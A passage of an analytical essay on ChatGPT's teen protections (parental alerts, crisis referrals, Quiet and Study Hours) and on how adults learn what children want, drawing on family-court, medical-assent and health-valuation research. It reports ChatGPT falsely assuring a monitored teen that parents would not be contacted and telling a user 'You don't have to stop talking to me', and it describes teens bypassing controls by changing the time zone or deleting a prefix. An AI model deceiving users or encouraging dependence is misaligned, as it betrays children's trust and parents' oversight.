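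Alerting a parent is not always the right response. One of the testers' invented teenagers was a 14-year-old girl whose mother was dead and who lived with an abusive father. In one message, she warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counts the lack of an alert in such conversations as a failure, but alerting that father could have been worse. She needed help from somebody else, which a system that can only notify the linked parent cannot provide.

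### Crisis referrals and other protections

Alerts matter less if the chatbot itself refers a child to someone who can help. The Institute therefore took 201 mental-health prompts that its psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource and counted what ChatGPT offered in reply.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
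| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed just over a quarter of the referrals. That figure overstates the problem, because a reply that told a teenager to talk to her mother at once still counted as a miss if it named no hotline, professional or medical resource. The fall in the referral rate from 77% to 74% is also a difference of only about six prompts. The changes within some topics were much larger. Replies about depression named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after it. For suicide and self-harm the figure fell from 88% to 77%, and for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

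ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Nearly every reply to these prompts had contained one, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but now only 13% did. This is a loss because the answer to "Have you fainted?" may distinguish an ordinary worry from an emergency. In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory but suggested speaking to an adult.

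Several protections worked. ChatGPT generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm and no restrictive eating plans, and it refused direct requests for romantic and sexual role play. It would not help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly told her to see a doctor. The Institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound but were less happy with the language. Responses had become shorter but harder to read, and their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on a matched set of prompts.

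Other features were weaker than a parent might expect:

- A teenager could escape Quiet Hours by changing the time zone on the device.
- During Study Hours, deleting a short prefix from a message was enough to get a finished assignment.
- Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.
- When a tester said that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

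The testers had given an age of 19 for the accounts that never switched to the teenage version. Over seven days, they used these accounts as young teenagers would, sending roughly 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, so a parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume the protections were on.

### OpenAI's reply and the assessor's funding

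OpenAI rejects much of this. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts. Its representative told Tech Times UK that the company first has to check the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous.

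The delay is reasonable, and it may explain many of the missing alerts. But the Institute checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. It would help to know how many, since two such accounts would be much weaker evidence than ten. Whether or not the delay explains the test results, it matters to families, because a worried mother may link the accounts on the evening she most needs an alert.

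In the rest of its reply, reported in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says its age prediction needs several kinds of evidence and can take up to two weeks. During that time, users get some added protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The Institute's seven-day test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after giving her age as 13, but it was too short to prove that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI could shorten the delay by acting on a plain statement of age. The company also says it deliberately lets users leave Study Mode during Study Hours, and that it chose this flexible design after consulting teenagers and education experts.

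On crisis referrals, OpenAI says that in its own larger dataset, hotlines appeared more often for users under 18 during the test period. Both claims could be true. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder, none of which needed one, so a rising total does not show that hotlines reach the children who need them. The Institute complains that OpenAI has not published the safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check.

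The Institute ran its two rounds of testing one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences, and it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Institute says it keeps full editorial independence, though it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. Funding from OpenAI would normally favor a lenient review, so it does not explain this harsh one. An advocacy group may gain attention from alarming results, but the published counts and example messages let readers judge many of those results.

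### How often an alert is right

A more sensitive detector would identify more children in danger but also produce more false alarms, and danger is rare enough that false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. The following calculation uses invented figures because OpenAI has not published its own.

Suppose that there are 1,000,000 linked accounts and that 0.5% of the teenagers, or 5,000, are in danger. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

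- Correct alerts: 5,000 × 90% = 4,500
- False alarms: 995,000 × 1% = 9,950
- Share of alerts that are right: 4,500 ÷ 14,450 = 31%

More than two-thirds of the parents alerted would therefore have a child who was not in danger, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of safe teenagers. It would also miss 500 teenagers in danger.

OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and thinks alerting a parent "so they can step in" is better than staying silent. This is right if parents who step in nearly always help and a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. But some parents will punish the child, mock her, or search her room and her phone.

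To include this, let *q* be the share of alerts that are right and *r* the chance that a parent reacts harmfully. Suppose that a helpful reaction to real danger is worth 10 points, a false alarm that the parent handles kindly costs 1, and a harmful reaction costs 10 whether or not the danger was real. These values are invented too. The average value of an alert is then:

*(1 − r) × [10q − (1 − q)] − 10r*

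Setting this to zero gives the share of alerts that must be right before alerting does more good than harm:

| Chance that the parent reacts harmfully | Share of alerts that must be right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 48% |

If every parent reacted well, alerting would be worthwhile even if ten alerts in eleven were false. If 31% of alerts are correct, alerting is still worthwhile when one parent in ten reacts harmfully, but not quite when one in five does. The model assumes that harmful reactions are equally likely in all families. But children in danger may be more likely than others to have a parent who makes things worse, which would make alerts less useful than the table suggests.

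Human review can improve the result a lot. If reviewers threw out 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly threw out 10% of the correct alerts, 4,050 correct alerts and 995 false ones would remain, so 80% of alerts would be correct. Alerting would then be worthwhile unless more than about 44% of parents reacted harmfully. But the number of teenagers in danger whose parents got no alert would rise from 500 to 950, and strangers would read some very private messages from thousands of others who were never at risk.

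The severity of the danger matters as much as the accuracy of the alerts. If a child could die from a mistake, stopping her is worth far more than 10 points, and a company should alert parents even when it is probably wrong. For a teenager who has skipped lunch twice, the benefit is much smaller, and the same number of false alarms would be hard to defend. A company should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of danger, and OpenAI would have to measure how parents react to set these thresholds well. It could start by asking the parent and the teenager separately, some weeks after an alert, what happened next.

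### Whether children should have secrets from their parents

The calculation treats a false alarm as a minor harm if it is handled kindly. Some philosophers would consider the harm greater. Bagattini argues that privacy is a precondition of autonomy as well as a protection against intrusion. A teenager works out what she thinks partly by trying out ideas she may drop a week later, and this is much harder if her parents may hear about each one. He discusses the philosopher Kay Mathiesen, who opposes parental monitoring of children's internet use. She holds that children have a right to keep information from their parents, and that serious reasons can outweigh this right but general worries about safety cannot.

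A child's need for privacy changes with age. Bagattini draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that suits the setting. A small child mainly needs adults to keep her personal details from strangers, while a teenager also needs some control over how she appears to her friends and family. A mother would expect a nursery to tell her that her son cried all morning, but most people would think it odd if, when he was 16, his school told her that he had cried because a girl turned him down.

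But parents have a strong claim to know when their child's life is in danger. They can do things that no chatbot or helpline can, such as staying with him overnight, locking away medicines or driving him to hospital. They are also responsible for him, and would have good reason to be furious with a company that knew and said nothing. This claim rests on what they can do to keep him alive, so it covers only danger to his life and doesn't entitle them to know his opinions of them or the girl's name.

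Bagattini thinks a parent can monitor a child without dominating her if the monitoring is open, follows rules that the parent can justify, and leaves her a way to challenge it. He thinks monitoring does dominate her if it is secret, one-sided or lacks a clear and proportionate aim. He borrows a distinction from the legal scholar John Eekelaar between a child's basic interests, such as health and safety, her developmental interests in learning to run her own life, and her interest in making her own choices now. Eekelaar complains that adults too often consider only the basic interests. On these terms, it is easy to defend alerting parents that a child is suicidal, because she cannot develop if she dies, but it is not easy to defend routinely reading her messages.

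OpenAI's design does fairly well by this standard. A teenager must agree to link the accounts, can see which settings apply and can leave. But the Institute published a reply in which ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old with a linked account that it would not contact the parents, even though alerts were on. This is worse than a missed alert because it makes open monitoring almost a trap. If a teenager confides in the chatbot because of that promise and their mother then gets an email, they have good reason never to trust it again.

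### Whether monitored children stop asking for help

Doctors have long faced this problem. In *Gillick*, Lord Fraser worried that girls would avoid doctors who might tell their parents. Many doctors now promise teenagers confidentiality with a stated exception for serious danger. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) tested such promises in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*. They played 562 California high-school students a recording of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return to such a doctor, compared with 62% when the promise had exceptions and 53% when the doctor did not mention confidentiality.

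The students were judging an imaginary visit to a doctor, so their answers may not carry over to chatbots. Telling them that confidentiality had an exception for danger put some of them off, but fewer than saying nothing about confidentiality did. This supports telling a teenager, before she confides in a chatbot, what would lead to an alert, who would receive it and what it would contain.

A loss of trust also makes alerts less accurate. Suppose, in the invented example above, that half of the 5,000 teenagers in danger stop telling the chatbot anything that could reveal the danger. The detector now catches 2,250 of them and raises about the same number of false alarms as before, so only 18% of alerts are correct. Alerting would then do more harm than good if more than about 9% of parents reacted harmfully, compared with nearly 20% before. The 2,500 who went quiet would also lose any benefit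 they might have got from the chatbot's advice.

In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 14-year-olds in Sweden and their parents. They found that parents knew about their children's lives mostly because the children told them, and much less because the parents kept track of them. A monitoring tool that makes a child less willing to talk can therefore leave her parents knowing less than before.

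### Monitoring apps and school software

Parents were using software to monitor their children's phones long before chatbots. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh et al., 2018) analysed 736 reviews of 37 parental control apps that children had posted in Google's app store, 76% of which gave the app a single star. The children complained that the apps restricted too much, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents, though some praised apps that helped them control their own habits. The reviews show what children object to, but not what most monitored children think, because angry children are more likely than contented ones to write a review.

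In another 2018 study, *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers. Parents who gave their children less independence were more likely to use the apps, and teenagers who had been victimised online or had trouble with their peers were more likely to be monitored. The survey does not show whether monitoring caused any of these problems or parents installed the apps because of them. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2024) reviewed later research in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* and found evidence of benefits, of harms and of no effect. These apps often show parents everything, so the results are stronger evidence against full access than against rare alerts about serious danger.

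School monitoring software is a closer comparison, because it also searches what children write and alerts an adult. In 2025, AP analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. That leaves a little over a third that deserved attention, which is close to the 31% in the invented example above. Other districts may differ, but the figure suggests that the example is plausible.

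School monitoring software does find some children in real trouble. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer et al., 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes accounts from school staff of at-risk students whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. The study also found very little research on whether the software prevents suicides. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, about six in ten students agreed that monitoring kept them from sharing their true thoughts online. That is a lot of children holding back for a benefit that nobody has measured well, though saving a teenager's life would justify a lot of discomfort.

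Schools have one advantage over a chatbot company, which is that a counsellor who gets an alert can talk to the student that day and find out whether an essay triggered it, before anyone calls her parents. OpenAI's reviewers see only what she wrote and can't ask her about it. If they are unsure, they have to decide whether to tell a parent before anyone has talked to her.

### Alerts about Mira

Mira's question about leaving the family's religion gives no reason for an alert, and none of OpenAI's published categories covers it. She could still be exposed by accident. If she writes that she can't go on living like this, meaning the weekly services and the pretence, the software may flag the message as a sign of suicidal thoughts. The email to her parents would not mention religion, but they would ask what she had been talking about, and she might have to choose between lying and telling them.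 The chatbot could clear this up quickly by asking what she meant. ChatGPT has almost stopped asking such questions, which is bad for her privacy as well as her safety.

Mira's request for a way to eat much less without anyone noticing falls in a category that OpenAI monitors. One such message does not justify an alert, because many teenagers who ask about dieting are not ill, and a parent who reacts with anger or remarks about her weight could make an illness worse. Before the chatbot asks Mira how she has been eating, it should tell her plainly that her parents may get a message if she seems to be in serious danger.

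If she answers that she fainted yesterday and has barely eaten since Sunday, a reviewer should notify the linked parent, unless she has said something that suggests the parent would hurt her. The chatbot should tell her about the alert and offer to help her speak to her mother first, without letting that delay the alert. Her parents need to know that the concern is about eating, that it may be urgent, and when she wrote the message, but not that she asked about religion the week before.

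The chatbot should tell her to get medical help that day, whether or not an alert is likely. Her parents may never have linked the accounts, or they may not read the email until morning.

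## Finding out what children want

Each of Mira's two questions could come from several different wishes. A girl who asks about leaving her family's religion may want to leave, to miss one weekly service, or to hear that other people have doubts too. An adult who guesses wrong may oppose a wish she never had. Asking her may not reveal what she wants, because children sometimes give the answer they think an adult wants. Researchers have therefore also given children pairs of options and watched which they choose, and chatbots can now talk with children for hours.

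### Interviews in custody and care cases

Family courts have long experience of asking children what they want. Under the Children Act 1989, a judge in England who decides where a child will live must consider the child's "ascertainable wishes and feelings" in the light of her age and understanding. The judge usually learns about them from a social worker at Cafcass, the public body that advises the family courts. The social worker meets the child without her parents and writes a report. When a local authority wants to take a child into care, the child also has her own representative and lawyer.

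Skilled interviewers ask a child what happens in an ordinary week, what she would change, and what she would like the judge to know. They avoid asking which parent she prefers, because choosing one can feel like betraying the other, and either parent may have coached her. Open questions work with quite young children. A six-year-old who cannot compare two custody plans can still explain that he hates changing homes on a school night.

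Cashmore and Parkinson (2008) interviewed 90 parents and 47 children aged 6 to 18 who had been through a separation in Australia. Most of both groups thought children should have a say, though both also worried about pressure and manipulation. Having someone else pass on the child's views can reduce the pressure. McIntosh, Wells and colleagues (2008), in *Child-Focused and Child-Inclusive Divorce Mediation*, compared two kinds of mediation. In one, mediators talked to parents about what their children needed. In the other, a specialist also interviewed the children and told the parents what had come up. Over the following year, parents in the second group were half as likely to start a new court case about parenting. The researchers did not assign families at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, some parents probably hear their child better through a third person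 than directly.

### Assent to treatment and research

Doctors usually ask only whether a child agrees to something adults have already proposed. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) defines *assent* as a child's uncoerced agreement after an explanation suited to her development. A parent normally authorises the treatment, and the child's assent is additional to that authorisation.

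Under American federal research rules, a child's failure to object does not count as assent. The rules set no minimum age for assent and leave that decision to ethics boards, although in 1977 a national commission suggested age seven. Researchers may go ahead without assent if a study offers an important treatment that the child cannot get elsewhere.

Asking for a child's assent can easily become an empty formality. If a nurse asks a seven-year-old whether he is ready for his injection, and gives it to him after he says no, he learns that his answer didn't matter. In 1995 the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors not to ask for a child's view unless they meant to weigh it seriously, and to be honest with a child whose treatment would go ahead anyway. Software designers should follow the same advice. If a screen announces new Quiet Hours and the only button is "OK", a teenager has no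 way to say no, and it would be more honest to tell her that her father has set them.

### Lundy's four conditions

Laura Lundy, a children's rights scholar at Queen's University Belfast, argued in *"Voice" is not enough* (2007) that people often shorten Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to "the voice of the child" and think they have complied once a child has spoken. She divided the right into four conditions.

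| Condition | What adults must provide | How a chatbot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A safe opportunity to form and express a view | It asks what she thinks of alerts only after sending one |
| Voice | Help with expressing the view | It accepts only fluent typed answers |
| Audience | A listener who has some responsibility for the decision | Her answer goes into a log that nobody reads |
| Influence | Serious consideration, and action where appropriate | The company has already decided |

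Chatbots are good at providing the first two of Lundy's conditions, space and voice. They are available at any hour, and they can rephrase a question as often as a child needs. They do much less for audience and influence, because the people who can change a rule or a setting aren't part of the conversation. A teenager might spend an hour explaining to a chatbot why its alerts frighten her without reaching anyone at the company. Lundy's conditions don't settle how much weight her view should get, but they do rule out asking for it with no intention of considering it.

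### Children who say what adults want to hear

Much of what psychologists know about leading questions comes from research on child witnesses. Leichtman and Ceci (1995) had a stranger called Sam Stone visit 176 children aged three to six at their preschools. He stayed for about two minutes and damaged nothing. Some children heard beforehand that he was clumsy and were later asked, in several interviews, questions that assumed he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear. When a new interviewer then asked about these events, 72% of the three- and four-year-olds in this group said he had done at least one of them. Far fewer children said so if they had heard nothing about him and were asked neutral questions.

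An interviewer's approval can distort children's answers as much as suggestive questions can. Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998) questioned 66 children aged three to six about another harmless visitor. Children agreed with 17% of false accusations when the interviewer used only suggestive questions, and with 58% when the interviewer also praised the desired answers and mentioned what other children had said.

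Even a neutral question can mislead a child if an adult repeats it. Samuel and Bryant (1984) tested whether children aged five to eight understood that rearranging a row of counters, or reshaping a lump of clay, does not change how much there is. Children made more mistakes when the adult asked the question both before and after the change than when the adult asked only afterwards. They probably took the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

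These studies are about facts, which an experimenter can check. A child's wishes are harder to check because there is no record of what she wanted before an adult started asking. But a child knows more about her own wishes than about a stranger's two-minute visit, and suggestibility falls considerably with age. At 14, Mira is unlikely to invent a ripped teddy bear, but she might still tell a disappointed-looking father that she enjoys the weekly services.

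Interviewers have found ways to reduce the problem. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) reviewed a structured method for interviewing children who may have suffered abuse. The interviewer first lets the child practise by describing a neutral event, and tells her that she may say "I don't know" and should correct any mistakes. Most prompts are open, such as "Tell me what happened", and specific questions come late in the interview. The method works with children from about age four, though the youngest give short answers. Parents normally stay out of the room, since even a silent parent can influence what a child is willing to say.

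### A questionnaire that needed somebody's preferences

An interview can show that a child dislikes both pain and missing school, but not how much of one she would accept to avoid the other. Health economists need to know this because public health systems compare treatments by how much they improve patients' lives. When they adapted a standard adult questionnaire for young people, they had to decide whose preferences to use.

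The EuroQol Group, an international research network, designed the EQ-5D-Y-3L questionnaire mainly for ages 8 to 15. Its five questions cover walking, looking after oneself, usual activities such as school and play, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each question has three possible answers, from no problems to a lot of problems, which makes 243 possible health states.

Children can generally describe their own health in a questionnaire, but not always reliably. *How do children understand and respond to the EQ-5D-Y-3L* reports problems with the answers of 64% of six- and seven-year-olds and 62% of those aged eight to ten, compared with 20% at 11 and 12. The answers also do not show whether a lot of pain is worse than a lot of trouble walking. That requires comparing health states, which adults do under EuroQol's valuation protocol by valuing each state for an imaginary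 ten-year-old.

### How choices become weights

The protocol relies on a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people repeatedly pick one of two options that differ in several ways. Mott, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Valuing EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States Using a Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked 1,000 British adults and 1,005 British adolescents aged 11 to 17 to choose between health states. Each person saw 15 pairs from the same pool of 150. The adults chose for a ten-year-old child, and the adolescents chose for themselves.

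The calculation starts from the idea that each health problem lowers a state's score by some amount, its weight, and that people usually pick the option with the higher score. They sometimes don't, because they are careless or care about something the survey left out. In the simplest version of the model:

*chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap between scores from people's choices. If 60 out of 100 people choose A, its score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40, which is about 0.4. One pair gives only one such gap, but with many overlapping pairs, a computer can find the weights that best fit all the answers. Mott and colleagues used a more flexible model in which the weights could differ from person to person, and reported the average weights.

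Consider a choice between two illnesses. Illness A causes a lot of pain and nothing else. Illness B causes a lot of trouble with walking and a lot of trouble with washing and dressing, but no pain. With the average weights from the two British groups, the scores are:

| | Adolescents, for themselves | Adults, for a ten-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| A: a lot of pain | −2.32 | −3.06 |
| B: a lot of trouble walking | −1.42 | −1.20 |
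| B: a lot of trouble washing and dressing | −1.12 | −0.98 |
| Total for B | −2.54 | −2.18 |
| Chance of choosing A | 56% | 29% |

A typical adolescent would narrowly prefer the painful illness, while a typical adult would choose the other one for the child. A treatment that relieved a painful disease but left children less mobile could therefore rate higher under the adults' weights than under the adolescents'.

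Adolescents can manage this kind of task. In the British study, 88% of them and 90% of the adults passed a test in which one option was plainly healthier. But 44% of the adolescents found it difficult to imagine the health problems, compared with 28% of the adults. When two options were almost equally bad, adolescents were also less likely than adults to pick the slightly milder one. They may have been confused, or they may have sincerely thought the state scored as milder was worse, since the researchers measured mildness by adding up the levels.

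Younger children need simpler questions. *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* (Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which children under seven struggled to rate health on a scale, and children aged 11 or younger struggled with questions about gambles. It also cites studies in which people aged 10 to 17 could pick the best and worst items from a list.

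Parents play a mostly practical role in these surveys. The British researchers reached adolescents through parents on an online survey panel, so no child took part unless a parent passed on the invitation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the parent then sat next to the child, which matters less for a question about walking than it would for one about parents.

### How adults' and adolescents' answers differ

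To compare the groups fairly, Mott and colleagues divided each group's weights for severe problems by its weight for severe self-care problems, which both groups considered the least important.

| Severe problems with | Adults | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walking | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Usual activities | 1.51 | 1.18 |
| Pain or discomfort | 3.12 | 2.07 |
| Worry or sadness | 2.65 | 1.93 |

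Adults and adolescents both put pain first and worry or sadness second. But adults considered severe pain more than three times as important as self-care, while adolescents considered it about twice as important. The differences between the groups for pain, worry and usual activities were statistically significant.

Studies elsewhere have found smaller or different gaps. Prevolnik Rupel and colleagues ran a very similar survey with 3,109 adults and 2,129 adolescents in Germany, Slovenia and Spain. The two groups' priorities hardly differed in Germany, but in Slovenia and Spain the adolescents gave relatively more importance to walking and self-care and less to pain. *Comparing Adolescent and Adult Preferences*, by Wang, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, found that 776 adolescents and 1,001 adults in Hong Kong ranked the five areas in the same order, though again the adolescents cared more about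 walking and self-care and less about pain. Results for mental health are less consistent. In an earlier study, Australian adolescents gave it more weight than adults did, the opposite of the British result.

The adolescents in Hong Kong reported more difficulty with the task than the adults did, and Wang and colleagues warn that the adolescents' data may be of lower quality. In the European survey, however, about 89% of adolescents gave answers good enough to use, compared with 79% of adults, although this varied by country.

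The surveys cannot show that adults misjudge what children want, because the two groups answered different questions. A 40-year-old may put up with pain herself and still refuse to let a child suffer it. The adolescents were also all older than the ten-year-old whom the adults imagined. The studies do show that adults' answers are an imperfect substitute for young people's own. The size and direction of the error varied by country and subject, so a company could not correct for it with one formula.

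### Imagining a ten-year-old

In *Why do adults value EQ-5D-Y-3L health states differently for themselves*, Reckers-Droog, Karimi and colleagues (2022) asked 25 adults to think aloud while they valued health states for themselves, for a ten-year-old and for a 15-year-old. The adults pictured themselves consistently but varied in whom they imagined as the child, and they found answering for the two young people more of a strain. They also focused on different health problems for the 15-year-old than for the ten-year-old, so a single imaginary child may not represent everyone from 8 to 15.

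Part of the interview used the *time trade-off*, in which a person decides how many years of life to give up to avoid an illness. Someone who thinks ten years with the illness is as good as seven years in full health gives life with the illness a value of 0.7. Participants gave up few years of a child's life, partly because they did not want other people to hold a grudge against them. Their answers therefore reflect concerns about guilt and blame as well as views about children's health.

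The way researchers ask can reverse the result. Kind, Klose and colleagues (2015), in *Can adult weights be used to value child health states*, collected 1,085 questionnaires in Germany, Spain and England, in which adults rated health states from 0 to 100. They generally rated the same state as worse for a ten-year-old than for themselves, and the difference was significant in 16 of 24 comparisons. Lipman, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021), in *Self vs. other, child vs. adult*, gave 205 students both a rating scale and a time trade-off. In the trade-off, the students gave states higher values when answering for someone else, whether a child or an adult. Adults can therefore consider an illness worse in a child but be less willing to shorten the child's life to avoid it.

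An average can also hide a disagreement. In *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations* (Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues, 2025), 200 Hungarian adults valued the same health states for a child and for themselves, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. But when people considered a severe state better than death for the child, they valued it at 0.32 for the child and 0.21 for themselves. When they considered it worse than death, they gave it a slightly lower value for the child. About a third of the participants agreed that a child's life is worth more than an adult's, and they tended to give relatively higher values for the child.

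The imaginary child's exact age seems to matter less. In *Age dependency of EQ-5D-Youth health states valuations on a visual analogue scale*, Retra, Essers and colleagues (2020) asked 310 Dutch students to rate health states for a child aged 4, 10 or 16. Most ratings barely changed with age. The main exception was a state with severe problems in washing, dressing and usual activities, which scored 59 for a four-year-old and 55 for a ten-year-old, presumably because four-year-olds need help with these things anyway.

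Parents choosing settings for a chatbot have one advantage over the adults in these studies because they have a particular child in mind. But guilt and fear of blame may also influence them. A father who turns on every alert may be imagining how he would feel if he missed something, rather than how his daughter would feel about the alerts.

### Whose values should count

People asked to value children's health states often wonder what right they have to answer. In *'Like holding the axe on who should live or not'*, Åström, Conte and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten Swedish adults and ten adolescents aged 16 to 18 after they had valued health states for a ten-year-old. Many in both groups felt awful about shortening a child's life, even an imaginary one. Having to confirm on screen how many years they would give up particularly upset them. Most found it easier to choose between two illnesses.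 One adolescent asked why anyone "except that child or that parent" should decide what was better. Everyone nevertheless finished the tasks, and the adolescents understood them as well as the adults did. The sample was small and mostly female, and the adolescents all came from one school.

People who favour using adults' values point out that adults pay for public health care through taxes and can vote on it. They add that adults have usually had more experience of illness, and that it may be wrong to ask a child to compare illness with death. In *Understanding Canadian stakeholders' views on measuring and valuing health for children*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) put these arguments to 15 people who worked in health care, research, government agencies or the drug industry. Twelve wanted adolescents to answer for themselves, and most thought this would work from about age 12. One objected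 that if paying tax earned people a say, richer people should have more say and unemployed people less. Seven worried about discussing death with children, while eight saw no ethical problem. The researchers interviewed no children, so this is evidence of what professionals think children should be asked.

The objection about tax is strong, because health systems already count the preferences of adults who pay no income tax. Taxpayers still have some claim to decide how much to spend on children's health, but not whether pain or immobility is worse for a 14-year-old, which they don't learn by paying for her treatment. EuroQol's method already separates these questions to some extent. The choice experiment measures the relative importance of each problem, and a separate time trade-off sets where the scale lies between full health and death. Mott and colleagues suggest that adolescents could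 take part in the first and leave the second to adults, which would avoid asking children about death.

In practice, valuations have so far used taxpayers' preferences. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong* (2026) relies entirely on adults' answers for an imaginary child. EuroQol has since approved a version of the questionnaire with five severity levels, and *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods* describes continuing debate about whose perspective to use for it.

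Parents who pay for a chatbot subscription are in a similar position to taxpayers. Paying gives them a reasonable claim to decide whether their son uses the chatbot at all, but it doesn't show what he would like the chatbot to do.

### What clicks and hours reveal

Companies usually know far more about what children do than about what children say they want. A video app records which clips a child watches to the end, and a chatbot company can measure how long a child talks and when they come back. Collecting this data works at any age, takes no effort from the child, and avoids leading questions, but the data is poor evidence of what the child wants.

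People often do things they would prefer not to do. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), which reports an experiment with American adults, estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of their social media use. There is little reason to expect children to do better. If a 13-year-old watches videos until two in the morning, the app's record of his viewing shows that the next video was hard to resist, but not that he had meant to stop at ten or that he will be angry with himself the next morning.

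Children may also use an app because their friends do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok. On average, they wanted $59 to leave while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A company looking only at usage would have concluded that these students valued the app highly, when many wished it did not exist. The pressure to keep up with friends is probably at least as strong for 14-year-olds.

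Children also choose from what they are shown, so a girl who is never shown a video about astronomy cannot click on one. Siblings share tablets, so one device's history may mix several children's choices. A long conversation with a chatbot may mean that the child is fascinated, lonely or unable to get a clear answer. Mira might read twenty pages about people who left her religion because she plans to leave it, or because she wants to win an argument with a cousin who did.

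When children can't say what they want, watching them is often the only way to find out. Nurses judge pain in babies and toddlers with the FLACC scale, which scores the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily someone can console the child, each from 0 to 2. A revised version for children with severe cognitive disabilities lets parents add their own child's particular signs, such as a sudden silence. Parents know signs that a stranger wouldn't recognize, though their hopes or fears may also affect what they see.

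Researchers can also learn what children want by offering them choices instead of talking with them. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1992) showed four children with profound disabilities 16 objects or activities, two at a time, covering all 120 possible pairs. How often a child reached for an item predicted fairly well what the child would later make an effort to get. This method differs from counting clicks because the researchers decided what to offer, gave every item an equal chance, and had no stake in which one the child chose.

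If a child can talk, her behaviour is more useful as a reason to ask what she wants than as a way to infer it. If a teenager says she likes having no time limit but logs in at three every morning, the chatbot could mention this and ask whether she is happy with it. She might welcome help stopping, or she might explain that she looks after a baby brother who wakes up then.

### Asking through a chatbot

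A chatbot can combine several of these methods by asking open questions, offering choices and noticing when a child's actions don't match her words, and it does not get impatient. Seo, Yang and Kim (2024) built ChaCha, a chatbot that encourages children to describe events in their lives and how they felt. Twenty children aged 8 to 12 tried it and talked about things like family trips and personal achievements. They came to see it as a close friend, which helps explain why they talked but is also a reason to worry about how much it could influence them.

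Allen and colleagues consider how a chatbot could help when a child needs medical treatment. They make an ethical argument with invented cases, so their paper doesn't show that such a system works. In their main case, 11-year-old Emily has a curved spine and may need an operation. She loves gymnastics and fears losing her flexibility. Her father wants the operation, but her mother does not. Emily goes quiet in front of the doctors, but at home she asks a chatbot whether she will be able to carry her school bag. It answers, helps her list questions for the surgeon, and directs her to stories from other young patients. Her parents use it separately.

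Emily's case shows how a child forms a preference, which interviews and surveys don't capture well. She has no settled preference at the start but forms one as she learns what the operation involves, so the explanations she gets are part of how she decides.

Small differences in wording therefore matter. Allen and colleagues had ChatGPT explain an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the body with a camera on a tube, to an eight-year-old and a 12-year-old. It told the older child that most people do not feel pain, and the younger one that she might get sleepy "so it doesn't hurt at all". An eight-year-old who agreed because of that promise would have agreed to something slightly different from what might happen. Newer models may do better, but any explanation simple enough for a young child has to leave something out, and somebody should check whether the omissions make the child more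 likely to agree or to refuse.

### Passing and settled wishes

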